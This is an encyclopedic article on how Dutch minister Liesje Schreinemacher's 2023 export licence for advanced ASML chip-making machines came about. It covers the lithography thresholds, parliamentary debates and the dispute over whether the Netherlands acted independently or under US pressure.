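# Liesje Schreinemacher and the alignment of Dutch chip export controls with US restrictions on China

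## Chip-making machines, export licences and the US rules of October 2022

Liesje Schreinemacher was the Dutch Minister for Foreign Trade and Development Cooperation from January 2022 to July 2024. In 2023 she introduced a national export licence for some advanced chip-making machines, so their makers need government permission to ship them abroad. The company with the most at stake was ASML, a Dutch manufacturer of the machines that print circuit patterns on chips. Schreinemacher announced the measure five months after the United States had restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them, and after months of American pressure on the Netherlands to follow. She called it a sovereign decision aimed at no particular country, but whether the Netherlands made it independently has been disputed ever since.

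Schreinemacher, a lawyer and former Member of the European Parliament for the liberal party VVD, took office with Mark Rutte's fourth cabinet. Geoffrey van Leeuwen took over for her maternity leave on 4 December 2023, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Geoffrey van Leeuwen to become Minister for Foreign Trade and Development Cooperation* (2023). She resumed the post on 15 April 2024 under a royal decree, the Eerste Kamer's *Besluit houdende het verlenen van ontslag aan Mr. G.E.W. van Leeuwen* (2024). Her successor took office on 2 July 2024, according to the Eerste Kamer's *Reinette Klever*. Schreinemacher was therefore in office for both the letter announcing the new licence requirement (March 2023) and the ministerial order imposing it (June 2023), while Van Leeuwen was formally responsible for licensing during her leave.

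### Lithography and ASML

A chip starts as a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. A lithography machine shines light through a photomask, a transparent plate that carries the circuit pattern, to transfer the pattern to a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Etching and depositing thin films of material then turn the pattern into transistors and wiring. This cycle repeats many times. Shorter wavelengths of light generally produce finer patterns.

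Five types of machine matter here. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, a 2023 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, ranks them in this order, from least to most advanced:

| Type | Light | In commercial use since |
|---|---|---|
| I-line | 365 nm | mid-1980s or earlier |
| KrF (krypton fluoride laser) | 248 nm, deep ultraviolet | late 1980s |
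| ArF dry (argon fluoride laser) | 193 nm, deep ultraviolet | late 1990s |
| ArF immersion | 193 nm, deep ultraviolet, through water | mid-2000s |
| EUV | 13.5 nm, extreme ultraviolet | late 2010s |

The three middle rows are deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Immersion machines are the best of these. They use the same laser light as the dry version, but a film of water between lens and wafer lets the lens focus more finely. Chipmakers can print even finer features with a DUV machine by exposing one layer several times with shifted patterns, a slow and costly technique called multiple patterning. Immersion machines therefore became the contested item in 2023. The Dutch government had granted no EUV licences for China since 2019, so EUV was hardly in question.

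According to CSIS, Dutch and Japanese companies held more than 99 percent of the world market for lithography machines, which expose wafers, in 2019. ASML was the only seller of EUV machines, and Japan's Nikon was its only rival in immersion machines. In early 2023, the most advanced machine from the leading Chinese maker, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, was an ArF dry prototype, which CSIS put more than fifteen years behind the Dutch and Japanese state of the art. The Netherlands is also strong in deposition equipment. ASM International, a separate company from ASML, makes machines that deposit films only a few atoms thick.

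### How a Dutch export licence works

Advanced chip-making machines are dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. In the Netherlands, the minister for foreign trade is responsible for controlling their export. Schreinemacher explained the system in a letter to parliament of 1 December 2022, included in the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2022), the lower house's file on arms export policy.

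The 42 states in the Wassenaar Arrangement agree by consensus on lists of arms and dual-use goods that they should place under licence. The European Union adopts those lists, with few changes, in its Dual-Use Regulation, which binds the Netherlands directly. A company must apply for a licence to ship a listed item out of the EU, but national governments decide whether to grant it.

Dutch officials review each licence application case by case before the goods leave. They consider the product's properties, what it could do, who will use it and in which country, and they draw on reports from the Dutch intelligence services. The review is meant to keep exports from contributing to weapons of mass destruction, conventional military use or human rights violations. A licence requirement is therefore not a ban, though it can have the same effect if the government refuses every application.

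For chip technology the cabinet thought these criteria too narrow. On 18 December 2020 it adopted an additional framework to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable end uses such as weapons, avoid undesirable strategic dependencies, and preserve Dutch technological leadership and Western standards. The Dutch government was therefore already treating chip exports as a strategic matter, and not just a question of weapons, 22 months before the US rules described below. But parliament learned of the framework only in confidence at the time, and the public description came in the December 2022 letter, two months after the US rules.

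What the Netherlands lacked in 2022 was a listing for DUV machines. The Wassenaar list covered lithography equipment only if its light had a wavelength shorter than 193 nm, or if it could produce a "minimum resolvable feature size" of 45 nm or less. The list defines that size by a formula:

feature size = 0.35 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. ASML's immersion machines have an aperture of 1.35, which gives 0.35 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 50 nm, so they fell just outside the list. The formula does not account for multiple patterning, as CSIS points out, so it understates what a factory can do with such a machine.

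Amending the list was close to impossible because the Wassenaar Arrangement decides by consensus and Russia, as a member, can veto changes. EU law lets member states act alone in some cases. Article 4 of the Dual-Use Regulation allows them to require licences for unlisted goods that may be used for weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that carry them, and CSIS expected the Dutch to use it. The Dutch order of June 2023 instead relied on Article 9, under which a state can control unlisted goods for reasons of public security or human rights.

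The government could also become stricter without changing any list, by replacing case-by-case review with a presumption of denial, under which officials refuse applications unless there is a special reason to grant them. CSIS warned that the Dutch might never publish such a change. A comparison of Dutch and American policy based only on published texts could therefore miss it.

### The October 2022 rules

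On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, released new restrictions on China in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The bureau argued that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers, partly through artificial intelligence, to speed up military decisions, improve autonomous systems, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and surveil its population. It added that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian companies and the armed forces, made it hard for exporters to know where a chip would end up.

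The United States also had a broader aim than keeping particular goods out of particular weapons. Kendler (2022), the official responsible, said in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* that the country would no longer settle for a relative advantage in foundational technologies but would seek "as large of a lead as possible". This resembles the third Dutch aim of 2020, though the Dutch wrote of preserving a lead rather than maximising it.

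Part of the package restricted the sale of finished AI chips and supercomputer components. The part that concerns the Netherlands restricted China's ability to make advanced chips itself, and it turned on three thresholds. A Chinese factory counts as advanced if it makes any of the following:

- logic chips (processors) at the 16 or 14 nm generation or below, or with transistors that rise from the surface instead of lying flat, such as the FinFET design;
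- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nm or below;
- NAND, the flash memory used for storage, with 128 layers or more.

The bureau then applied several controls, which overlap.

A new entry in the US control list, 3B090, named 11 kinds of tool that needed a licence for any shipment to China, whichever factory was buying them. All 11 were deposition tools, which lay down metals such as cobalt and tungsten, and none was a lithography machine. Kendler said that only the United States produced these tools. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) summarises comments from companies that disagreed. One argued that the cobalt electroplating equipment could be available from foreign makers, and another said the same of certain chemical vapour deposition tools.

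The end-use control was much broader. It required a licence for any item under US export jurisdiction, however ordinary, if the exporter knew the item would be used to develop or produce chips at a factory above the thresholds. For chip-making equipment and materials, exporters also needed a licence if they did not know how advanced the factory was. A parallel provision covered goods for building chip-making equipment in China. CSIS gives the example of SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips. SMIC could expect to be refused all US equipment for its 14 nm plants. For its 28 nm plants, it could still buy general-purpose tools but not the 11 on the list.

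The bureau judged applications according to who owned the plant. Chinese-owned plants faced a presumption of denial, which CSIS describes as effectively a ban. Plants in China owned by companies from the United States or allied countries got case-by-case review, and the Commerce Department soon gave Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers one-year authorisations to keep supplying their factories there. The published Dutch criteria did not require officials to presume refusal when the buyer was Chinese, so a Dutch official might approach the same kind of application very differently from an American one.

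The last control applied to "US persons", meaning American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under US law, including their foreign branches, and anyone physically in the United States. From 12 October 2022 they needed a licence to ship, help to ship or service equipment for advanced Chinese factories, even if the equipment had no American connection. As a result, numerous American executives, engineers and scientists in China's chip industry soon resigned, lost their jobs or moved to other work, according to *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* (2023), a survey of the rules by international lawyers.

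### Why Dutch firms felt the rules only indirectly

A DUV machine built in the Netherlands was not on the American equipment list, and shipping it to China did not generally bring it under US jurisdiction on that basis alone. The October 2022 rules extended that jurisdiction to some foreign-made goods, mainly advanced chips, supercomputer components and supplies for 28 named Chinese entities. Schreinemacher accordingly wrote in her December letter to the Tweede Kamer that the measures affected Dutch companies "indirectly", through their American subsidiaries and American staff.

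In practice, ASML could still ship an immersion machine to an advanced Chinese factory and have a Dutch engineer install it, but an American colleague needed a US licence even to service it. Parts from ASML's light-source business in San Diego also needed a licence if they were going to that factory. The company could get around some of these restrictions, but not all, by reassigning work. The Dutch government said its priority at that point was to clear up the uncertainty for its companies. It was also talking to the United States about softening unforeseen effects on fair competition between chip-equipment makers.

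### Why the United States needed the Netherlands and Japan

The controls had an immediate effect even without allies. Chinese imports of chip-making equipment were down 40 percent in November 2022, according to *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase*. The worry was that in later years foreign firms would sell what US firms no longer could, a practice known as backfilling.

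CSIS argues that the US rules gave Dutch and Japanese companies an incentive to replace American tools in China. These companies had mostly stayed out of the niches where American firms were dominant, because developing rival tools would cost billions of dollars and win them little of the market. Once American firms had to leave China, the same investment could win a monopoly in a large and growing market, and the newcomers might then compete with American firms everywhere else. CSIS estimates that China alone would need decades to replace the missing American tools, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. It shows no working for either figure and plainly favours the policy, so both are best treated as rough, though the argument doesn't depend on them. If the companies that disputed the equipment list were right that foreign versions of some tools already existed, backfilling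 could have begun even sooner.

American companies made much the same complaint to the Bureau of Industry and Security. They said that if the United States acted alone, foreign customers would design US parts out of their products, and that the bureau should have secured international agreement first. The bureau replied that the security concerns were too urgent for it to wait.

Lithography machines were the chip-making equipment China could least replace, but no American company made any to compete with ASML's or Nikon's, so a ban on American sales would not have stopped China from buying them. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US Congress and president, recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan align their export licensing towards a presumption of denial for EUV and immersion lithography equipment going to China. The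 US rules of October 2022 nevertheless did not list Dutch immersion machines.

Countries normally get others to adopt an export control through the Wassenaar Arrangement, and Kendler said the bureau would propose its new equipment entries there in 2023. The proposal had little chance because Russia was a member and could block it. Unless the United States was prepared to claim jurisdiction over machines built in Europe and Japan, it would have to persuade the Dutch and Japanese governments directly.

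## The Dutch government's case that the decision was its own and aimed at no country

The Dutch position became public on 18 November 2022, six weeks after the US rules, when the newspaper NRC printed an interview with Schreinemacher. "The Netherlands will not copy the American measures one-to-one," she said, as translated by The Japan Times (2022). She said the Dutch would make their own assessment, in consultation with partners such as Japan and the United States. According to van Gerven's trade press report, *Dutch “won’t copy” US export controls, says trade secretary*, no Dutch official had spoken out on the matter before.

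In the longer extracts in WorldECR's *Dutch will restrict China chip exports ‘on their own terms’* (2022), Schreinemacher said the Netherlands did want tighter controls, had been talking intensively with the Americans for two years and might reach a deal within months. But she said the United States "cannot simply impose such changes on us", and that the Dutch could negotiate as a sovereign party because "the Americans need us too". She also expected the Netherlands to introduce some controls by itself, according to the South China Morning Post's *Dutch minister says can’t blindly follow US diktat*. The licence requirement of 2023 was therefore consistent with what she had said in the interview.

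In January 2023, two days before Prime Minister Rutte was due to discuss export policy with President Biden, Schreinemacher said on television that the Netherlands would not summarily accept the US rules, but she called some American worries "justified", as the South China Morning Post's *Netherlands won't summarily agree to US export restrictions on China* reported. Asia makes 80 percent of advanced chips, and she thought such chips could end up in military use or be turned against the Netherlands. This is the most plausible form of the Dutch case, since a government can act on fears it shares with an ally without following the ally's orders.

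Schreinemacher made the same case in parliament on 22 November 2022. (Her spoken and written statements to parliament are translated here from Dutch.) The Tweede Kamer's *Vragenuur*, the record of the question hour, shows that Koekkoek, an MP for the pro-European party Volt, asked whether it was wise for the Netherlands to take a first step towards the United States. Schreinemacher replied that she saw any export restriction "not so much as a step towards the US" but as a new Dutch judgement about national security. It would be based on the concerns behind the 2020 framework: unwanted end use, strategic dependence and technological leadership.

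Hammelburg, an MP for the coalition party D66, then described the matter as an American request to the Netherlands and Europe to think about their security. Schreinemacher said he had caught the essence of the debate, and talked about Europe's dependence on single countries for chips, face masks and raw materials. She did not deny the American request, but claimed that the Dutch would answer it on their own grounds.

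In 2026, the cabinet still held that each country is responsible for its own laws. In answers to parliament in the Officiële bekendmakingen, the government's official publications, it opposed an American bill for that reason, because the bill would apply to exports from allied countries.

### Why she would not bargain through the EU

Koekkoek thought the Netherlands was too weak to face the United States and Japan alone, and wanted it to negotiate alongside Germany and France. Her party colleague Dassen had already asked in writing whether the Dutch would be stronger in a European negotiation. Schreinemacher replied on 8 November that export control is a national power and the European Commission has no authority to act, though the Netherlands did seek a united European line (Dassen and Schreinemacher, 2022, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*). She did not address whether the Dutch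 would get a better result by negotiating with others.

She gave a more revealing answer in the question hour. She said that if the Netherlands put its technology in a European "basket" and the EU then negotiated with the United States, the Dutch might find that they had given DUV away and were "even further from home", a Dutch idiom for being worse off. Germany, she said, was part of the network of companies around ASML but did not have the technology. She did not explain how the Dutch might lose out, but other member states could plausibly have accepted limits on DUV exports in return for American concessions elsewhere. Those with no lithography industry would lose little if ASML lost sales, and they had other disputes with Washington that autumn, above all over American subsidies for green technology.

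This is a persuasive account of Dutch interests, but it fits less well with the claim that any restriction would be a security judgement, because anything a government could give away in a negotiation must be something it is willing to negotiate about. Schreinemacher openly told MPs that Dutch economic interests counted alongside national security, and had acknowledged to Dassen that economic motives could lie behind the proposed restrictions.

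Koekkoek returned to the point in a committee debate on 21 December, reported in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2023). She had read that Japan had already agreed to join the Americans, saw this as a way to pressure the Dutch, and argued that a united Europe could push back harder. She also said the Netherlands should ask whether its own security or the economic interest of the United States was at stake. Schreinemacher agreed that the Dutch had to make their own assessment. She said security and economic interests could coincide, but security came first. She did not explain why the Netherlands could resist better alone.

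In the same debate, Schreinemacher regretted that the EU had failed to agree on a common list in its dual-use legislation, which had left member states with different national lists. She wanted other member states to control the same goods, but did not want them to bargain over Dutch goods.

### A framework older than the US rules

The best evidence that the Dutch had reasons of their own is that their framework for chip technology predates both the US rules and Schreinemacher's time in office. The cabinet adopted it on 18 December 2020. That day Sigrid Kaag, who then held Schreinemacher's post, wrote to parliament, offering to inform MPs confidentially about an "additional strategic framework" for the export control of semiconductor technology (Kaag, 2020, *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking*).

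In her letter to the Tweede Kamer of 1 December 2022, Schreinemacher wrote that under the framework the government would also consider the strategic position of Dutch companies, the global interconnectedness of the chip industry and "geopolitical dynamics". How officials applied the framework's three aims could change over time.

Given that flexibility, the framework is not evidence that the government was already planning to restrict DUV machines. It was in force throughout 2021, when ASML sold about 2 billion euros' worth of older machines to China. The framework guided decisions on licence applications, and DUV machines needed no licence. The cabinet would have had to add them to the list of goods requiring one before the framework could affect them, and it did not do so for more than two years.

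Schreinemacher explained the change by pointing to the technology. She told the committee on 21 December that people may once have thought certain machines could make only ordinary household chips, but that the same machines could make advanced ones when combined with other technologies. She said the government also had to watch how other countries used the machines and whether those countries sought a monopoly. Her technical point is sound, as multiple patterning shows, but she named no development since 2020 that had prompted the change and said she could not reveal much about the substance.

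The United States was also interested in ASML before the framework existed. The Dutch refusal to license EUV machines for China followed a pressure campaign by the Trump administration, according to the South China Morning Post. In October 2020, two months before the framework, Kaag (2020) gave MPs confidential information about an ASML licence application. She said the application's special importance justified a one-time exception to the cabinet's rule of never discussing pending applications. When Koekkoek raised EUV in the question hour, Schreinemacher replied that those machines were on the Wassenaar list through an agreement among many countries, not a bilateral deal with the United States. Her reply did not explain why the government withheld the licence that the listing made necessary.

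Schreinemacher hardly mentioned artificial intelligence in explaining the Dutch decision. She mentioned it once in the December 2022 letter, when describing the US rules, as an example of what American chip technology is used for, and not at all in the March letter. The US government had justified its rules mainly by reference to AI and supercomputers, while she based her case on weapons, dependence and technological leadership. This is some evidence that the Dutch reasoned separately, though a control on chip-making machines will affect the supply of AI chips whatever its stated purpose.

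### The March letter

In her 20 December 2022 replies to questions from Hammelburg, Sjoerdsma and colleagues, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2022), Schreinemacher was still telling MPs that no change of policy was at issue. On 8 March 2023 she announced a policy change. Her letter, *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (Tweede Kamer, 2023), gives the fullest explanation of why the Netherlands acted and why it did so on its own.

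She began by saying that as chip-making technology advanced, exports that had once been harmless could come to affect security, including exports of goods that did not yet need a licence. The cabinet had concluded that it should extend the controls to very specific technologies in which the Netherlands had a unique and leading position, such as the most advanced DUV immersion lithography and deposition. She described the selection as careful and as precise as possible, using the word *chirurgisch* ("surgical"). This precision was meant to avoid needless disruption to supply chains and to take account of fair competition between countries.

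The rest of the letter suggests that the Netherlands chose a national measure because the alternatives were blocked or slow. Schreinemacher preferred an international control and promised to submit proposals to the Wassenaar Arrangement. Since Russia could block them, the Netherlands would draw up a national list at the same time, as EU law permitted. It would notify the Commission and the other member states, which could then adopt the same requirement. She noted that no member state had ever used that provision and that many had no immediate reason to, because only a few countries have this kind of equipment.

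In her March letter, Schreinemacher wrote that talks with international partners had "also" shown that specific additional national measures were necessary, which somewhat weakens the claim that the decision was the government's own. She also changed the framework's third aim slightly. In December it was to preserve Dutch technological leadership "and Western standards", but in March she left out the standards. She did not explain the omission, though the shorter version fits better with a policy said to be aimed at no country.

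ASML's reaction supports the description of the controls as narrow. In its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023), issued the same day, ASML said it would need licences for its most advanced immersion systems and expected no material effect from the measures.

### The June order

Schreinemacher signed the ministerial order on 23 June 2023. The government gazette, the Staatscourant, published it on 30 June as the *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), and it took effect on 1 September. Its central provision bans anyone from exporting advanced chip-making equipment from the Netherlands without the minister's permission. "Export" here means shipment out of the EU's customs territory, so a sale to Germany needs no licence.

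The exporter applies to the customs service and has to state the final destination, the recipient and the end user. The minister can attach conditions to a licence, and can later withdraw it for reasons of foreign and security policy. The order covers the following equipment, together with specially designed parts and the associated software and technology:

| Equipment | Purpose |
|---|---|
| EUV pellicles, and machines for making them | Thin membranes that protect the photomask in an EUV machine |
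| Lithography machines above a set performance | Printing circuit patterns |
| Atomic layer deposition equipment for certain metals | Laying down the metal that sets a transistor's threshold voltage |
| Epitaxy equipment for silicon and silicon-germanium | Growing crystal layers at 685 °C or below |
| Plasma deposition equipment for insulators | Filling gaps under 25 nm wide between metal lines |

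The lithography entry shows what "surgical" meant in practice. The Dutch kept the 45 nm resolution limit from the Wassenaar list but lowered the constant in the formula from 0.35 to 0.25. ASML's immersion machines had come out at about 50 nm, just outside the old limit. Under the new formula the result is

0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 36 nm

which falls well inside it. A dry machine focuses through air, so its numerical aperture has to be below 1, and at the same wavelength it cannot get below about 48 nm. Changing one constant thus brought in immersion machines and left out every dry DUV machine.

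The order also limits the Dutch licence requirement to DUV machines with a "dedicated chuck overlay" of 1.50 nm or less. This figure measures how accurately the machine aligns a new pattern with one it has already printed on the wafer. Multiple patterning depends on this alignment, so the requirement covers the DUV machines best suited to making advanced chips.

The government expected 24 applications at first and about 20 a year after that, costing companies at most 54,000 euros a year. It said the requirement would cover only a small part of the affected companies' products. These figures are consistent with a narrow measure, but the number of applications and the cost of filing them are a poor guide to the value of the machines or the sales a company loses when the minister refuses an application.

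The stated reason for the controls was public security. In the explanatory note, Schreinemacher argued that chips made with this equipment could be crucial to advanced weapons, and that the government had to be able to check the end user beforehand. She also mentioned significant long-term effects on the security of the Netherlands "and allies", without specifying those effects. She relied on public security partly out of legal necessity, since Article 9 of the Dual-Use Regulation does not cover technological leadership. Yet her letters listed preserving that leadership as one of the three aims against which officials would judge each application. She did not explain in the note how this aim fit with the public security justification.

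In a committee debate on 6 July, reported in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2023), Schreinemacher told MPs that World Trade Organization members may restrict exports to protect national security, but that this exception was "not a blank cheque" and any measure must be necessary, proportionate and as undisruptive to trade as possible. A short list with a security rationale is easier to defend under that test than a broad attempt to hold back a competitor.

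In the same debate Futselaar, an MP for the Socialist Party, asked the central question in the dispute, which was whether the cabinet would have taken this step without a direct American request. Schreinemacher replied that the Dutch had talked with the United States, Japan, South Korea and European partners, but had made the assessment themselves, based on risks to national security and their own intelligence. Her claim about how the cabinet reached its decision is a serious one, since a government with its own intelligence does not have to take an ally's word for a threat. But she did not say whether the cabinet would have acted without the American request.

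### What "country-neutral" means

When the government published the order, it called it "country-neutral", like Dutch export control policy in general (Government of the Netherlands, *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2023). Schreinemacher had explained the term that spring, when Eppink, an MP for the right-wing party JA21, asked why she had not named China in the March letter. She answered on 11 April that Dutch policy is country-neutral and that officials weigh each application separately, considering the country of destination among other factors (Eppink and Schreinemacher, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, 2023).

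The licence requirement is therefore neutral between countries. ASML has to apply for a licence to export a listed machine to Taiwan or the United States, just as it does for China. The destination matters when officials decide whether to grant the licence. Suppose a Taiwanese and a Chinese chipmaker order identical machines. Officials ask the same questions about both orders, but may find a military risk in only one, and so approve one sale and refuse the other. If most refusals involve Chinese buyers, the control is still country-neutral in Schreinemacher's sense, even though nearly all its effect is on China.

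A country-neutral rule does have practical advantages. If the Dutch had required licences only for China, a buyer elsewhere could have obtained a machine without one and passed it on. When Eppink asked about this risk, Schreinemacher replied that officials consider diversion in every application and can refuse a licence if they have reasonable doubts. The machines are also too large and complex to reinstall just anywhere, and Dutch staff, who need export licences for that work, have to set them up. A neutral rule also leaves room to approve a harmless sale to China. Even for strategic goods other than weapons that are going to China's defence industry, the foreign ministry described the condition as an export licence, not a general ban (Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken, 2025).

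But measures can target a country without naming it, and the circumstances count against the government's claim that these were aimed at none. In *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (2023), a letter of 21 April, Schreinemacher responded to a newspaper report that China had warned the Dutch cabinet over ASML. She wrote that the "country-neutral measures" were under discussion with other countries, "including China", the only one she named. On 6 July, during a debate about China, she presented the new order to MPs as part of the vigilance that trade with that country required.

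In the same debate, Futselaar raised China's newly announced export controls on gallium and germanium, two raw materials, as an example of how China answers trade restrictions. Schreinemacher said they looked like very generic measures, not directed at any particular country. Anyone who accepts that description of the Chinese controls should accept it for the Dutch ones too. But few of the MPs in the room seemed to think the Chinese announcement was unrelated to the Dutch one, and a Chinese reader could fairly be just as sceptical about the order of 30 June.

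Eppink also objected to case-by-case review. He argued that a clear dividing line would give more certainty, while separate decisions would create grey areas through which Dutch technology could end up in the wrong places. He asked whether each licence would become a matter of international bargaining. Schreinemacher answered that the risk of unwanted end use varies between transactions with the same country, so the government has to judge each one before the goods leave. She said it would make these decisions nationally and on the merits. She foresaw no end date for the measure, though the minister could withdraw it if it was no longer needed. The cabinet would consider controlling more common technology if exports of it proved harmful.

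Her answer is a good defence against the charge of targeting a country, because a government that wanted to block China outright would not need such distinctions. It offers companies less reassurance. In December 2022 Amhaouch, a Christian Democrat MP, had complained that businesses cannot know where they stand if the criteria keep changing, and in July Eppink warned that manufacturers feared their products would be next. Schreinemacher conceded that adding a new technology to an older machine could suddenly give it a military use, and that the government's view would change accordingly.

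Case-by-case review also makes the claim of neutrality hard for outsiders to check. The foreign ministry publishes monthly overviews of the dual-use licences it has issued, including those for China. But the cabinet does not normally discuss pending applications, and the overviews leave out sales that companies gave up because they expected a refusal.

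## The case that the United States set the course, with Japan alongside

The case for American influence begins in 2018, when the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell a $150 million EUV machine to a Chinese customer, which press reports identified as SMIC. US officials then began a campaign to stop the delivery, according to *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, a January 2020 Reuters article based largely on unnamed sources.

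US officials first examined whether they could block the sale themselves. US rules could require a licence for many high-tech products shipped to China from other countries, but only if American components made up more than 25 percent of the value. The Commerce Department audited the EUV machine, and one source told Reuters that it fell short of the threshold. The Trump administration then turned to persuasion. American and Dutch defence officials met several times, and in June 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged Rutte to stop the sale. When Rutte visited the White House on 18 July, he received an intelligence report on what could follow if China acquired the technology. Shortly afterwards, the Dutch government decided not to renew ASML's licence.

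News reports give different years for the start of the refusals. A Reuters story carried by TechCentral in December 2022 gives 2018, while one carried by the South China Morning Post a month later gives 2019. The licence records support 2019. Reuters found in the foreign ministry's public database that ASML's licence expired unused on 30 June 2019, and that the ministry issued no new one in the eight weeks when it would normally have considered a renewal. In 2018 the Dutch were still granting a licence, and the American pressure was only beginning.

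ASML denied at the time that American pressure had caused the delay, and a spokeswoman said the government was still processing the renewal, according to the South China Morning Post's *Dutch chip maker ASML denies reports*. But a pending application is not evidence against pressure, and the US ambassador, Pete Hoekstra, confirmed in January 2020 that the US had applied it. "We have made it very clear to the Dutch," he told the Financieele Dagblad, according to Dutch News' *US ambassador confirms pressure to refuse ASML export licence for China* (2020).

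This history weakens Schreinemacher's reply to Koekkoek that EUV was controlled through the Wassenaar list and not a bilateral deal. CSIS points out that the founding documents of the Wassenaar Arrangement leave each member solely responsible for allowing or denying a transfer, and the Dutch had approved this sale under it in 2018. The American campaign is the best-documented change between the approval and the refusal, although Rutte may have found the intelligence report convincing on its merits.

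### American requests in 2022

By the summer of 2022 the Biden administration wanted the Dutch to stop sales of DUV machines too. Bloomberg's *US Wants Dutch Supplier to Stop Selling Chipmaking Gear to China* (2022) reported on 5 July, citing unnamed people, that American officials were lobbying for a ban and were most concerned about immersion machines. The issue had come up when Deputy Commerce Secretary Don Graves visited the Netherlands and Belgium in late May and early June. Graves also met ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, who opposed a ban because he considered DUV a mature technology.

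ASML sold 81 immersion machines in 2021 and Nikon sold four, according to figures from a Chinese securities firm that Bloomberg cited. An American policy against selling immersion machines to China therefore depended almost entirely on the Dutch government, which was not yet willing to go along. Rutte said in June 2022 that he was against reconsidering trade relations with China and wanted the EU to develop its own policy.

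Dassen, the Volt MP, asked Schreinemacher whether Graves had requested a DUV export ban from her on 1 June. She replied on 8 November that she could not comment on the exact content "because of the confidentiality of this conversation" (Schreinemacher (2022), in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Dassen over de nieuwe Amerikaanse wet*). She thus confirmed the conversation but neither confirmed nor denied the request. Dassen also asked whether American officials wanted the Dutch to match their planned restrictions. She said only that the two governments regularly discussed exports of advanced technology, including American policy initiatives and what these meant for Dutch companies.

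If Bloomberg's account is right, the United States asked for limits on DUV machines four months before it published its own October rules. Those rules gave it another reason to want Dutch help, which was to prevent backfilling. But DUV machines, which it had already asked about that summer, were also the most prominent item in the March letter.

The pressure increased after October. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Alan Estevez, the Commerce Department's under secretary for export controls, planned to visit the Netherlands in November to press for wider restrictions on ASML, according to *US to Amp Up Pressure on Dutch to Block Chip Gear Sales* (Leonard, Koc and Wu, 2022). The article's sources did not expect the visit to produce an agreement, though Estevez had said in late October that he expected a deal with allies in the near term. On 22 November Koekkoek told the Tweede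 Kamer that a high-level American delegation had visited the Netherlands the week before and then gone on to Brussels. In the week of that visit, NRC printed the interview in which Schreinemacher refused to copy the American measures, so her remarks may have been partly a negotiating message.

In the committee debate of 21 December, recorded by the Tweede Kamer, Koekkoek asked why the United States had changed its mind about DUV machines. As she understood it, the Americans themselves had insisted in 2014 on taking the machines off the Wassenaar list, and now wanted them back on. Schreinemacher answered that the Netherlands weighed its own interests and gave most weight to security, but did not say whether Koekkoek had the history right. If Koekkoek was right, the Dutch were reconsidering a technology that the United States had only recently thought safe to leave off the list.

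### The December reports and the ministers' answer

On 7 December Bloomberg reported that Dutch officials were planning new controls and that an agreement could come the next month. Five days later it reported that Japan and the Netherlands had agreed in principle to join the American restrictions, according to Carpenter (2022), in *Japan and the Netherlands just picked sides in the U.S.-China cold war*. In the version of the story in Malheiros (2022), *Japan, Netherlands to join U.S. in China chip curbs*, the sources were people not authorised to speak publicly. They expected both countries to announce at least some of the October measures within weeks. One said the Japanese government had first had to overcome opposition from companies that did not want to lose Chinese sales.

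Hammelburg and Sjoerdsma, both of D66, asked whether the cabinet had agreed to export restrictions, why it had not informed parliament, and what the Netherlands would get in return. Schreinemacher and the foreign minister, Wopke Hoekstra, replied on 20 December.

 

Schreinemacher and Hoekstra (2022), in *Beantwoording vragen van de leden Hammelburg en Sjoerdsma*, said that confidentiality prevented them from discussing talks with partner countries, and that they would inform parliament of any policy change, which was "not at issue at the moment". The cabinet could have agreed in principle to future controls and still have said truthfully that policy had not yet changed. MPs had received a confidential briefing on 8 December, so some may have known more than the public answer contained. But anyone relying on that answer alone would have had little reason to expect the announcement eleven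 weeks later.

### The January 2023 understanding

Schreinemacher made her most forceful public statement of independence on the television programme Buitenhof on 15 January. Silicon UK's *Dutch Minister Queries Compliance Over US Chinese Export Controls*, drawing on Reuters, quotes her as rejecting the idea that after two years of American pressure "now we have to sign on the dotted line", and adding, "And we won't." But she also said that the October rules had changed the playing field. She was consulting Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Germany and France, and wanted other countries to restrict any technology that the Netherlands put on a control list. She was therefore already discussing the conditions under which the Dutch would act.

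Rutte met President Biden two days later. The White House press secretary confirmed that the chip restrictions "did come up", according to DW. Rutte told Dutch television that he thought the two sides could reach a good outcome "step by step", according to Reuters' *Dutch PM Rutte sees progress in talks on US chip export restrictions*, which said the talks concerned American requests for the Netherlands to adopt the October rules. The Dutch side disputed that this amounted to pressure, and one reply quoted in The National (2023) was "I don't experience it like that at all." *Dutch Dilemma*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CEPA, read Rutte's talk of gradual progress as a diplomatic admission of disagreement and argued that the Dutch resented what they saw as American bullying.

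The decisive talks took place in Washington on Friday 27 January. Bloomberg's *Biden Wins Deal With Netherlands, Japan on China Chip Export Limit* (2023) broke the news that day, citing unnamed sources. They said that the Netherlands would stop ASML from selling at least some immersion machines to China, that Japan would set similar limits on Nikon, and that the governments planned no public announcement. Putting the controls into law could take months.

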